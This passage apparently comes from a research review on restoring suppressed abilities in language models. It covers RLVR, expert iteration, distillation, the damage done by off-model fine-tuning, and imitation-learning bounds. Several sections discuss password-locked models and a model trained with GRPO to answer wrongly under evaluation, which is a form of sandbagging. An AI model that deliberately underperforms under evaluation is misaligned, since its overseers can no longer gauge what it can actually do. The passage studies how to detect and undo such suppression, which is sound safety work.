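| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
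| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR mostly re-weights solutions that the base model could already produce, and that it loses a few of them. With many attempts at 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those. The base model also assigned low perplexity to the trained model's solutions, although this check used only two problems. When a 7B model instead learned from the written reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, its pass@k rose above the base model's at every k, so outside data can evidently add solutions that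 the model's own samples lack.

One objection to pass@k is that it gives credit for lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted a problem as solved only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and used another language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR beat its base model at every k up to 1,024.

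Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable GSM8K questions. They found at least one sound argument for 24 of the 25 questions the base model had answered, and for 23 of 25 for the model after RLVR. They also found the crossover in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. But the samples they read by hand were small, and Wen and colleagues cite another group's RLVR model that kept its lead over the base model on a newer set of programming problems. Guessing probably explains some of the crossover in mathematics, but it explains the one in code poorly.

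Other replies report that RLVR does make new problems solvable, at least for a time, and several studies from 2026 followed this change during training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all of 256 attempts. Some became solvable, but the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others. When the researchers restricted updates to problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Updates on easier problems could lower it. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports a training run on a trillion-parameter model in which pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The researchers call the first phase an expansion, in which training finds reasoning patterns that had been dormant since pretraining.

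Part of the disagreement is about terminology. If a model has a 0.001 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail all of 256 attempts 77% of the time. RLVR might then find a success, reinforce it and make the problem solvable. One researcher could call that a new ability and another could call it re-weighting. The label doesn't matter for restoring a suppressed behaviour, because the aim is to make a behaviour the model already has more likely.

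Other work from 2026 still supports the re-weighting explanation. *What Broke & Why* reports that RLVR raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concluded that RLVR changed models' output distributions but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that, without outside exploration, RLVR mainly re-weights the model's own samples, and that it can make the model settle on a wrong way of answering based on too few samples.

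As of late 2026 the dispute has narrowed but is not settled. Much of the evidence suggests that RLVR concentrates probability on answers the model could already give. Researchers still disagree about how far a long run on well-chosen problems can extend the range of answers the model can give. Neither side claims that training can reinforce a success that never occurs. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a formal argument that no algorithm of this kind can make progress if the base model produces no correct answers.

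### When reinforcement learning did the suppressing

The same results give some idea of what p might be after reinforcement learning has suppressed a behaviour. Yue and colleagues found that training increased the number of problems that the model never solved in their samples. Zhao and colleagues call this kind of loss "support attrition". But in the run with Qwen2.5-7B, pass@256 fell by only three to five percentage points, so the model could still produce most solutions that the training did not favour within a few hundred samples. These losses were side effects, and training that penalises a behaviour directly could push p much lower.

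When Le and colleagues used GRPO to make a small model answer wrongly under evaluation, its accuracy fell to 4%. At that rate, a batch of 640 would still contain about 26 right answers, which would be plenty for expert iteration. But some might be accidental, because a model can pick the right letter without using what it knows. Greenblatt and colleagues' reward-only experiments don't settle whether 26 such answers would be enough, because they all used models locked by supervised fine-tuning rather than GRPO.

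### Getting the first success

If p is too low, the developer can try to raise it before she starts to filter, by looking for a prompt that brings the behaviour out more often or by using a few outside examples first. When GPT-J failed a problem, Zelikman and colleagues gave it the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the hint and trained on the reasoning as though the model had produced it without help. After one round with hints, accuracy on adding two-digit numbers rose from under 1% to 32%. Without hints, the model generally added longer numbers poorly until it had mastered shorter ones.

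Hints helped less on other tasks. They raised final accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and only from 10.1% to 10.7% on GSM8K. Hints also require the developer to know the right answer, so they are of little use if she can recognise good behaviour but cannot specify it in advance.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum for problems on which the model has no correct attempt to reinforce. Starting with easy problems might be enough to restore a suppressed ability if the suppression is weaker on them, since restoring the ability on one kind of problem often restores it on others. If the model fails on the easy problems too, this approach does not help.

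### Answers that only look good

So far the check has been perfect. Suppose instead that it accepts every good answer but also a fraction f of the bad ones. The share of accepted answers that are good is then

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With f = 0.01, 84% of the accepted answers are good when p = 0.05, but only 9% are when p = 0.001. The rarer the behaviour, the more accurate the check has to be, so a check that works well for improving a common skill may be useless for recovering a suppressed one.

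Greenblatt and colleagues' check for code required each program to produce the reference outputs within half a second. They also tried a looser signal, in which GPT-3.5-Turbo rated how correct each program looked. This sped up training at first, but code quality eventually declined because the highest-rated programs were not always correct.

Critiques had a weaker check. The researchers set the similarity threshold at 0.8 after labelling 50 critiques by hand, and they used the same measure to score the trained models. Some of the measured recovery could therefore come from critiques that resemble good ones without identifying the fault.

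Even an exact check of the final answer can pass answers reached by incorrect reasoning. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so about 20% of random guesses are right. If 5% of a model's answers rest on correct reasoning and the rest are guesses, only about a fifth of the answers that pass rest on correct reasoning. Wen and colleagues prove that GRPO should still make correct reasoning more common on average, as long as it leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. But their proof treats all incorrect reasoning as a single group. By the same formula, a particular kind of incorrect reasoning also becomes more likely if it passes the check more often than the model's average answer.

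Searching harder for rare successes can mean that a larger share of the correct answers come from incorrect reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues found this when they sampled at a higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied. The models trained on these answers were consistently worse, and in arithmetic the written working eventually became meaningless. Yuan and colleagues improved their smaller models with samples drawn at a temperature of 0.7, but their filter rejected solutions with wrong calculations as well as those with wrong answers.

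## Do outside demonstrations recover capability or teach a style?

Outside demonstrations can recover capability or teach a style, and they often do both at once. An example answer contains both a solution and a way of writing it down, and SFT makes every token in the answer more probable without separating the two. Training on the example may bring out an ability the model already has, but a model that lacks the ability may learn only to sound capable.

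### What the copies of ChatGPT learned

In early 2023, many developers hoped to match ChatGPT by fine-tuning a freely available model on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations from public sources. About 70 crowdworkers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

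Automatic tests did not support these ratings. On every benchmark in the study, including tests of factual knowledge and coding, the imitation models were no more accurate than the models they started from, and sometimes less. Training on more conversations did not improve accuracy, but using a larger base model did.

Training had improved the style of LLaMA's answers. The correlation between their length and the length of ChatGPT's answers rose from −0.11 before training to 0.62 after 150 million tokens, close to the 0.67 between two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt. When ChatGPT used a list, the trained model did so 81% of the time, up from 13%. GPT-4 judged 98% of the trained model's answers to have an authoritative tone, up from 57%. In one example, the best imitation model explained a machine-learning method with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but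 the explanation was completely wrong.

Narrower imitation worked better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge about Wikipedia subjects, and trained the models on those instead. ChatGPT scores 31 on the test.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
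| ChatGPT's answers to similar questions | 22 | 27 |

The narrow data closed 36% of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and 64% for the larger one. Its 6,000 pairs probably contained few of the facts in the test. Gudibande and colleagues think that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to extract that knowledge. The scoring may also have affected the results, because an answer counts only if it matches the reference exactly. A model trained to chat can lose marks by giving the right fact in a longer reply, so LLaMA 7B's score could have fallen from 17 to 10 without any loss of knowledge.

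The study shows that people can mistake a copied style for ability, which is a problem for any developer who judges a restoration by reading the answers. It does not show that outside demonstrations fail to restore hidden abilities, because LLaMA's missing knowledge was absent, not suppressed. For some behaviours, though, the style is what the developer wants. The imitation models also became less toxic because they learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT does, so copying another model's manner may be enough to restore a model's restraint about giving advice.

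### Traces of reasoning carry a style too

Later work on distillation (training one model on another's output) was more encouraging. Instead of conversations, researchers used long written reasoning that led to a checked answer. Yue and colleagues found that a 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning could solve problems that its base model failed even with many attempts. Some training sets were very small. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) describes two well-known recipes, s1 and LIMO, which use at most a thousand worked solutions and go over them 5 and 15 times, respectively.

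Not all of these successes show that the student learned something new. Sheikh describes s1 and LIMO as reshaping a skill that the base model already has. In Sheikh's own experiments, Qwen3.5-9B-Base solved 94.7% of a set of competition problems without added training when Sheikh started its answer with the marker that opens a block of reasoning.

Students also copy their teachers' habits. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) measured backtracking, where a model stops and revises what it has just written. The base model, Qwen3-8B, backtracked in every answer, 11.9 times per thousand tokens. The training answers, written by Kimi K3, did so only 0.23 times per thousand tokens, possibly because Kimi K3 had seen the correct result and been told to be concise. After training on these answers, the student's rate was 0.27, and later training on its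 own output hardly changed it.

A habit like this may affect accuracy in a model that writes out its reasoning. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers used logical connectives and human-sounding expressions about as often as R1 did. The researchers suggest that R1's way of reasoning is probably more effective. If so, copying the style would be part of how the student improved. Students can also pick up bad habits. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2026) found that some teachers were poor at recovering when the reasoning went off course, and that their students inherited this weakness even from correct answers. Filtering demonstrations for correctness would therefore not reveal the fault.

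A teacher's style might therefore help a model that has no good way of reasoning and harm a model that already has one. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports this contrast in competitive programming. Training on solutions by GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from another developer, improved Qwen3-8B-Base but worsened Qwen3-8B, the version that had already learned to reason.

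### Why ordinary chat data can damage mathematics

*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* (2026), a study posted on the forum LessWrong, examined the cause of such losses. The researchers fine-tuned each student on a teacher's answers to Alpaca, a set of everyday chat requests. They used LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small number of added ones. They tested the students on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks: IFEval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions; MMLU; and two mathematics benchmarks, MATH-500 and Olympiads.

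The losses were mainly in mathematics, and their size depended on the combination of teacher and student models. MMLU requires only a single-token answer, while the mathematics problems usually require a long chain of reasoning. Within MATH-500, scores fell more on the harder problems. With 200 problems, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus seven points, so only the larger drops are good evidence of a real loss.

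Qwen students lost ability even when they learned from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which are stronger than they are, so the losses don't seem to come only from imitating weak teachers. The researchers also fitted a line relating each student's loss to the performance gap between teacher and student, and it predicted a substantial loss even with no gap. The teacher's strength may still have played some part, since a student might infer from chat answers how capable their writer is and then perform at that level on other tasks. However, the Llama models, which are bad at mathematics and tended to harm other students, accounted for most of the relationship between gap and loss. Without them, the correlation fell to 0.389.

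The perplexity of a teacher's answers predicted the loss only weakly. It was another candidate explanation because training on text the student assigns low probability might change its weights erratically. The researchers also trained students on lists of three-digit numbers written by Llama-8B, which did much less harm than the chat answers despite having higher perplexity. Perplexity could still help a developer choose between demonstrations of the same task.

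The researchers also tested whether training had only added noise to the weights, which should harm a model in every context. They trained students on an equal mixture of their own answers, labelled "mode A", and the teacher's answers, labelled "mode B". The students lost mathematical ability in mode B but not in mode A, much like a password-locked model. This shows that a student can learn the teacher's manner without losing its own ability. It is weaker evidence about training on the teacher's answers alone, because the mode A examples may have protected the ability.

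### The case for an unfamiliar reasoning style

The researchers favour the explanation that the training makes a student reason in a style it is bad at using. By style they mean the phrases a model tends to use, the order of its steps, how it breaks up a problem and how it checks its work. Qwen models, for example, set out mathematics with LaTeX and headings, and often format chat answers the same way. After training on Llama-8B's answers, which rarely use this formatting, they stopped using it even on mathematics problems. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had taught each model to reason only in its own way, but they did not test this.

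Their strongest evidence is that training the student on its own earlier chat answers quickly repaired its performance. Everyday chat could hardly have taught competition mathematics, so most of the ability must have survived. In a follow-up with Qwen3-30B-A3B, *how to reduce capability degradation from off model sft*, the best result came after only 320 examples, when the researchers first measured it.

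LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, which might make a repair unusually easy, so the researchers repeated the test while training all the weights. Qwen recovered completely, but Llama-70B, which had also lost ability in both mode A and mode B, recovered only in part. The researchers suggest that Llama-70B could not easily distinguish its own answers from Llama-8B's, though they can't explain why this would matter only when all the weights change.

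A successful repair does not show that reasoning style in particular was the problem, because the student's own chat answers also restore its usual length, tone and layout. Other tests look at reasoning more directly. In one, researchers started a damaged Qwen model's answer with text from the undamaged model's answer to the same problem, then let the damaged model continue. Any model benefits from being given part of a solution, so they also gave the same openings to Llama models. As the openings got longer, the damaged Qwen model improved much faster than the Llama models, which suggests it could still reason in its old style once it had started.

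The lists of numbers also fit this explanation, since a list has no reasoning style to copy. But they are very unlike both chat and mathematics, so they might have been harmless for other reasons.

A more direct comparison used two Qwen3 models, including Qwen3-8B, that can either reason before answering or answer at once. The researchers trained both models on a teacher's answers with reasoning switched off, then switched it on again for the test. The models lost less ability than when training had changed their reasoning text. This suggests that developers whose models have such a switch can limit the loss by turning reasoning off during training and on again afterwards.

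The last experiment used inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt called for the teacher's style so that the student could produce it without adopting it as a habit. The researchers removed that part of the prompt before testing the student. It consisted of ten chat requests with Llama-8B's answers, placed either in the system prompt or in earlier turns of the conversation. This reduced the loss in Qwen-235B and DeepSeek but helped much less in Llama-70B and Qwen-4B. Ten answers by Qwen-30B, used as a control, never helped. So when the method works, it works because the prompt shows the teacher's style, not merely because it contains examples. This explanation is less certain for the students that the method failed to protect.

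The researchers describe these pieces of evidence as individually weak but convincing together, and report two results that fit less well. If training had only hidden the ability, a damaged model should catch up with the original when both get many attempts at each problem. In one of these results, the gap between Qwen-30B and its damaged version on Olympiads narrowed as the number of attempts rose to 64, but it did not close. Some ability may have been lost, or 64 attempts may have been too few. For example, if a change of style cut the chance of solving a problem from 5% to 0.5% per attempt, the original would solve it within 64 attempts 96% of the time and the damaged model only 27% of the time.

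The other awkward result is that reinforcement learning, using GRPO on Olympiads problems, restored some students better than others. The researchers suspect that better settings would have helped. It is also possible that reinforcement learning improved the students' use of the new style without bringing back the old one, which would be a slower way to recover.

The study covers only a few model families, mainly Qwen and Llama, and most of the repair experiments used a single teacher, Llama-8B. Training settings could also account for some of the damage. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a smaller learning rate can substantially reduce the loss of general capabilities from fine-tuning on specialised data. The losses may therefore differ in size in other training runs, though the learning rate would not explain why some teachers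 did more harm than others.

### Does it matter who wrote the example?

The pirate experiment is the most informative control in the study. Training models on their own pirate-style answers did little harm, even though those answers were off-policy, meaning the models would not normally answer that way. If examples had to be strictly on-policy to be safe, this training should have done damage, so it seems to matter more that the model wrote the examples itself.

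Pirate talk barely affected mathematical performance, although few styles are as unfamiliar on the surface. The harmful part of another model's style must therefore be something other than vocabulary, perhaps the order of steps or the habit of checking them. A model that talks like a pirate probably still works through a problem in its own way.

Still, whether an example is safe doesn't depend only on who wrote it. The larger Qwen model's rewrites were safe in de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment. Huang and colleagues found that examples written by the student itself can do harm when they trained Qwen3-8B on solutions to programming-contest problems from several sources. The scores are percentages of problems solved on two tests.

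| Who wrote the training solutions | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 25.35 | 18.75 |
| The student, with the teacher choosing the best of five | 26.06 | 18.32 |
| The student, after seeing the teacher's answer | 19.26 | 14.22 |
| The teacher, GPT-OSS-120B | 22.10 | 8.73 |
| The teacher and the student in turn | 36.69 | 25.43 |

The student's own solutions did harm only when it wrote them after seeing the teacher's answer. Huang and colleagues warn that this kind of rewriting can introduce shortcuts. A student that has seen the answer can skip working it out, so its reasoning may be a poor example of how to solve the problem, even in its own words. In the pirate experiment, the models had no extra information when they wrote their answers. The effect of an example seems to depend on both who wrote it and what information the writer had.

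For the solutions in the last row, the teacher wrote the technical passages, such as code and calculations, and the student wrote the final answer and connecting remarks such as "Okay, let's see". The teacher supplied up to 77.65% of the tokens, yet this was the only method that clearly improved the student. This is good evidence that the teacher's content was useful and its style hindered the student.

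Length may explain part of the result. The researchers capped the student's reasoning at 40,000 tokens. At that limit, GPT-OSS-120B scored about 11 percentage points lower on OJBench than the jointly written solutions, but with 64,000 tokens it scored slightly higher than they did. A student that learned to reason at such length might have run out of tokens before it finished. *TraceForge* (2026) proposes a cleaner comparison that keeps the teacher's answer fixed and rewrites only the reasoning in the style of the student's model family.

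### Telling recovery from imitation

A student that becomes more accurate than its teacher must have got the extra accuracy from somewhere else. Password-locked models trained on Llama 7B's answers did better than Llama 7B. But the extra accuracy need not come from a hidden ability. Suppose a teacher answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise makes varied mistakes. A student that learns to give the teacher's most common answer to that question will be right every time. The comparison can also depend on conditions such as the token limit, as it did for GPT-OSS-120B. A student that only equals its teacher may still have hidden ability, because some locked models learned to match mediocre demonstrations closely. The comparison is of no use when the teacher is better than the student could ever be, and developers who use such a teacher usually chose it for that reason.

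Improvement on tasks that the demonstrations did not cover is stronger evidence of recovered capability, because the student had no answers to those tasks to copy. Locked models often regained one subject after training on another. In a more extreme case, training on chat answers restored competition mathematics, even though the answers contained almost nothing about the task. But general habits can also transfer. If the demonstrations teach a model to work more carefully, its scores may rise on many tasks where no ability was suppressed, which may be why some of Taylor and colleagues' harmless decoys improved. A lack of transfer does not show that the ability is absent, since some locks cover only one task.

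Recovery from very few examples suggests that the model already had the ability, because a handful of examples contains too little information to teach a difficult skill. Sheikh used a form of this test with a threshold fixed in advance. Two versions of the 9B model had been trained on the base model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems, one on 579 solutions repeated about eight times each and the other on 4,480 solutions used once each. Both solved about 95% of the test problems. After Sheikh trained both on everyday instructions at a high learning rate, the version trained on repeated solutions fell to 59.3%, while the other stayed at 94.7%.

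Sheikh decided beforehand to call the lost ability suppressed if five updates of reasoning training closed three quarters of the gap between the damaged and undamaged versions of the model. One update raised the damaged version to 84.7%, and five updates, using 160 examples in total, closed 98% of the gap. The undamaged version barely changed under the same training, so the damaged version's gain did not come simply from learning more mathematics.

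Even so, a few examples can teach an easy task, such as beating a tic-tac-toe opponent that always makes the same moves. Slow recovery is also ambiguous, because some locks take more training to undo than others. Deciding in advance how many examples count as few, as Sheikh did, helps keep researchers from choosing the threshold after they see the results.

Scoring accuracy separately from format prevents some mistakes that the other tests do not. After the instruction training, both of Sheikh's versions stopped opening their reasoning blocks, and each solved about a third of the problems or fewer. Their ordinary scores differed by only 9.7 percentage points, but when Sheikh opened the block for them, the difference was 35.4 points. The ordinary score had combined the loss of the habit of reasoning before answering with the loss of the ability to reason well.

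Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) found in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* that fine-tuning on ordinary answers can leave a model that still gives plausible final answers but no longer writes out valid reasoning. A developer who scored only the answers would miss this.

However, a model can need training on a format, not just a prompt in that format, before it shows what it can do. When the damaged model stopped too early, Sheikh added the word "Wait" and let it continue. This recovered only 41% of the extra loss after the instruction training, and 6.5% after a different stage that had rewarded answers without reasoning. Under another rule fixed in advance, these results meant that the model had really lost the ability, but the recovery after five updates overturned that conclusion. Twenty updates on chat answers that showed how to open a reasoning block, reason and close it, with almost no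 mathematics, closed 97% or 98% of the gap after either stage.

Researchers can also examine parts of a solution instead of only scoring the whole. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gives a student model the first part of a correct solution and measures how often the student can finish it. A high success rate shows that the student can use that kind of reasoning, but not that it would ever have started it alone. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces the sentences a distilled model writes on new problems by comparing how probable each one was under the teacher and under the student before training. If the decisive sentences were already fairly likely under the original student, training probably made existing reasoning more common. A sentence that was much more likely under the teacher shows the teacher's influence, but the original student may still have been able to write it.

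All of these tests are more informative when researchers use the same demonstrations to train a control model that is known to lack the ability. If the control improves as much as the suppressed model, the demonstrations probably taught the task. Jain and colleagues used a control of this kind when they retrained the story feature that their models had stopped showing. Most real models have no such control, so researchers have to use a similar model that never went through the suppressing training. The thresholds are also uncertain, because Sheikh and the off-model researchers both caused the damage by supervised fine-tuning. A limit such as five updates may be too strict for an ability that reinforcement learning has suppressed.

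## How does distribution mismatch change the number of examples needed?

Distribution mismatch is the difference between the answers in the training data and the answers the student would write itself. It can raise the number of examples needed because part of each training update goes to learning unfamiliar wording. A student trained only on others' answers also gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes. Several studies have found that familiar data works better, but most compare accuracy after a fixed number of examples, and they train ordinary models rather than ones with suppressed behaviour.

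### Where the training signal goes

Before a model picks a token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. The SFT loss on a token to which the student gave probability p is −log p. The derivative with respect to the token's own logit z is

∂(−log p)/∂z = p − 1

so training pushes the logit up with a strength of 1 − p. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.1, and one to which it gave 0.05 contributes 0.95.

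Unfamiliar wording therefore gets as strong a push as an unfamiliar step. Suppose that a demonstration solves x + 5 = 12 with the words "Whence, transposing, x = 7", and that the student gives the tokens these invented probabilities:

| Token | p | 1 − p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whence | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| transposing | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| , | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| x | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| = | 0.95 | 0.05 |
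| 7 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Only the last token, the 7, depends on solving the equation, and it receives 18% of the total push. The phrase "Whence, transposing," receives 74%. If the demonstration had been "So x = 7", and the student gave "So" a probability of 0.7, the 7 would receive 52%. The push on the 7 is 0.6 in both versions, but its share matters because common training algorithms rescale each update to a roughly constant size, and the rest of the update changes weights that the student uses for other things.

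*Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) describes SFT as a form of distillation that uses the tokens the teacher happened to write in place of its full distribution over tokens. If the teacher wrote "Whence" but was almost as likely to write "So", the training data records only "Whence".

This effect shrinks as training goes on. Once the student assigns high probability to "Whence", the word adds almost nothing to the loss, and a student whose demonstrations all come from one writer has to learn that writer's phrases only once. Mismatch may therefore increase the number of passes through the data more than the number of examples needed, which would fit the finding that one demonstration, repeated hundreds of times, can unlock a password-locked model.

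The student's own samples contain few tokens to which it assigns low probability. If the developer trained on all of them, the gradients would cancel out on average, because the student already produces those answers at the same rates. The useful training signal comes from removing the answers that fail the check.

### Mistakes that compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied learners that imitate an expert through a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation the learner faces next. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the text so far, and the decision is the next token. After a mistake, the model has to continue text unlike the expert's, so further mistakes become more likely.

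Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the worst-case bound for such a learner. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the student disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. Over T steps,

extra cost ≤ εT²

If the student instead disagrees with probability ε in the situations that it meets itself, the bound becomes

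extra cost ≤ uεT

where u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant. When a mistake is beyond repair, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm called DAgger to meet the condition for the better bound. It first trains a student on the expert's demonstrations. It then runs the student, collects the expert's choice of action for every situation the student reached, and trains a new student on all the data gathered so far. After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting students satisfies the better bound, apart from a constant term. In this case, ε stands for the lowest error that any single student of that type could reach on the collected situations.

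For an answer of 500 tokens with ε = 0.001, the first bound is 0.001 × 500² = 250 mistakes. The second, with u = 1 and without DAgger's constant, is 0.001 × 500 = 0.5. A simple case shows where the square comes from. If a student follows the expert with probability 0.999 at each token until its first mistake, then gets every later token wrong, it makes about 107 mistakes on average in 500 tokens and about 368 in 1,000.

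Unlike DAgger, rejection sampling doesn't show the student the right continuation after a mistake. The student learns to recover from mistakes only through correct answers in which it happened to make one and fix it.

### Why the worst case overstates the loss for language models

The bounds count every disagreement with the expert as a potential mistake, but some disagreements are harmless, such as when the student writes "So" where the expert wrote "Thus". A model can also recover from many real mistakes, for example by redoing a wrong sum.

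The mathematics is less pessimistic too. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed imitation with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss that SFT uses. They assumed that the same network makes all the decisions and that the student is capable of representing the expert exactly. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, the student's expected shortfall is then at most of the order of

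R · log|Π| / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the student could represent, and R is the range of the total payoff. If the payoff is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, R is 1 however long the answer is, so the number of demonstrations needed doesn't grow with T. For experts that act partly at random, as language models do when they sample, the shortfall shrinks more slowly as n grows. Under these assumptions, even a student that can consult the expert about its own mistakes cannot do better in general.

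Foster and colleagues also tested this in small experiments. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer episodes did not noticeably increase the student's shortfall. Longer sequences did increase it in a text task that required closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this increase to the expert's behaviour becoming harder to represent.

The assumption that the student can represent the expert therefore matters. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that when this assumption fails, the student's error relative to the best possible student can grow in proportion to the length of the text. One example is distilling a strong teacher into a weaker student. The limit also applies to the token-by-token losses used when an expert corrects the student's own text, so on-policy training does not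 remove it. A suppressed model is probably safest with answers from its own earlier version, because the same network once produced them, whereas it may be unable to represent GPT-4's way of writing.

On-policy correction can also help with short answers. Foster and colleagues constructed a two-step task in which the expert's first step is very complicated, but any error in it is easy to correct in the second. A student that learns only from demonstrations needs more of them as the first step gets more complicated. With DAgger, the student can ignore the first step and learn the correction from a few attempts. The researchers call the example somewhat contrived, though it resembles a demonstration that presents a simple solution in elaborate prose.

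The quadratic bound is still in use, and *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives a version of it for distilling reasoning. The bound seems to matter little for locked models, since long answers, where mistakes can compound the most, needed the fewest demonstrations.

### Does familiar data teach more per example?

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama2-13B on different answers to the same questions, usually 1,000 per task. Both models are old, but the comparisons are unusually direct. The table gives Mistral's percentage accuracy on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), the algebra problems in MATH, and ECQA (multiple-choice commonsense questions with written explanations).

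| Training answers | GSM8K | MATH algebra | ECQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 41.3 | 18.5 | 50.4 |
| Written by people | 43.4 | 20.6 | 68.0 |
| Mistral's own correct answers | 44.9 | 25.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4's answers | 59.7 | 30.2 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4's answers, told to go step by step | 57.4 | 23.9 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4's answers, in less familiar wording | 54.7 | 23.1 | 70.2 |
| Mistral's answers, minimally corrected by GPT-4 | 56.2 | 31.4 | 69.9 |

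GPT-4's answers had lower perplexity under Mistral than the human ones, and the researchers argue that this familiarity made them better training data. Extra detail doesn't seem to be the reason, since on algebra the step-by-step answers were over a third longer than GPT-4's ordinary ones and gave worse results.

The less familiar answers are the best test because GPT-4 paraphrased its solutions while keeping the meaning. On algebra, the familiar versions had a perplexity of 2.10 and led to a score of 30.3%, while the unfamiliar ones had a perplexity of 4.66 and led to 23.1%. Llama2-13B showed smaller differences in the same direction, down to 0.1 points on ECQA. When the researchers repeated the comparison with Claude 3.5, the familiar versions led to the same scores as Claude's unaltered answers, so the comparison is probably between originals and paraphrases. Paraphrasing may have made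 some solutions less clear as well as less familiar.

Familiarity isn't enough by itself. Mistral's own correct answers should have been the most familiar to it, yet they worked much worse than GPT-4's. They covered only the problems Mistral could solve in five attempts, and on ECQA, where they did worse than human explanations, many had reached the right option through unsound reasoning. GPT-4's minimal corrections kept most of Mistral's wording but fixed its mistakes, and the corrected answers worked about as well as GPT-4's own. Both familiarity and quality seem to matter, but a small difference in familiarity may not matter once the answers are sound, since Llama's corrected answers worked almost as well for Mistral as Mistral's own corrected answers did.

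Plain perplexity is also a crude measure of familiarity. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found that wordy, repetitive answers can have low perplexity even when the student would hardly ever write that way. Their alternative, self-aligned perplexity, is computed with a prompt that contains one of the student's own answers to a different question and an instruction to follow its style. The score then depends more on how closely a candidate answer matches the student's style.

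Using 50 examples from each candidate source to choose training data for Mistral-7B, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-7B gave an average accuracy of 64.19% across 16 tasks, compared with 62.97% for the average source and about 63.5% for the best single source. The gain was small, but it was larger on tasks where the student model was still improving. Where going from 100 to 1,000 examples raised accuracy by less than 2%, the source of the answers barely mattered. Locked models may be an extreme case of this, because they improved little between 4 and 512 demonstrations on long-answer tasks.

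In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of familiarity while leaving the human solutions unchanged. They excluded from the loss every token with a perplexity above 2.5, meaning a probability below 0.4. This removed 20% to 24% of the tokens, those for which the loss gradient on the token's own logit has a magnitude above 0.6. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on the task being trained, either Python programming (MBPP) or MATH.

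| Model and task | Human solutions | Human solutions, masked | Model's own filtered answers |
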